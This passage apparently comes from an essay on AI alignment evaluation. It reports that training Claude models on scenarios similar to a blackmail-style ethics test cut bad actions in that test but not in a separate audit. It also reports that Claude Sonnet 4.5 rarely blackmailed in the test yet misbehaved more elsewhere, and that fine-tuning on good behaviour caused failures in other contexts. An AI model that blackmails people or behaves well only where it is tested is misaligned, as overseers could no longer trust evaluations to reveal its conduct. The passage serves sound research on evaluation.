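| Similar scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| Same, larger set | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test's nearly eliminated the bad actions in the test but didn't reduce bad behaviour in a separate automated audit, so the test became a poorer guide to behaviour outside it. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making the model much better in general.

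The last row is a counterexample. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so the conversations look quite unlike the test. Training on them matched the best result from the similar scenarios with one twenty-eighth of the data and gave the best overall result in the audit. Both models score 1% on the test, but that score is much better evidence for the model trained on advice, because its training data didn't resemble the test.

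The rate of bad actions depended heavily on the quality of the advice. It rose from 1% to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises also improved the test results, even though the model never needed the tools.

Anthropic's released models are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because they differ in many ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, in situations very different from the test it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on the similar scenarios.

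### Good behaviour in the wrong context

Training can also create failures where there were almost none. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned only on examples of good behaviour carried that behaviour over to a different context, where it was inappropriate. The experiments measured failures in the second context before and after training, which a test for moved failures should also do.

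| Topic of the second context | Failure rate before training | Failure rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |

The ranges cover several models. On a third topic, physical safety, the Qwen models showed a similar rise. The Llama models already failed often on this topic, and their failure rates rose by at most 6.3 percentage points.

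These increases are far too large for random variation in the tests to plausibly explain, and they occurred under conditions the training data didn't cover. If the same training improved behaviour in its original context, this is risk shifting in the sense used for banks and investors. But the models gained nothing from failing in the second context. They generalised too broadly, whereas Basak and Shapiro's investor deliberately leaves unprotected the outcomes that cost the most to protect. A developer who checked every training example would find nothing wrong, and would discover the problem only by testing the second context.
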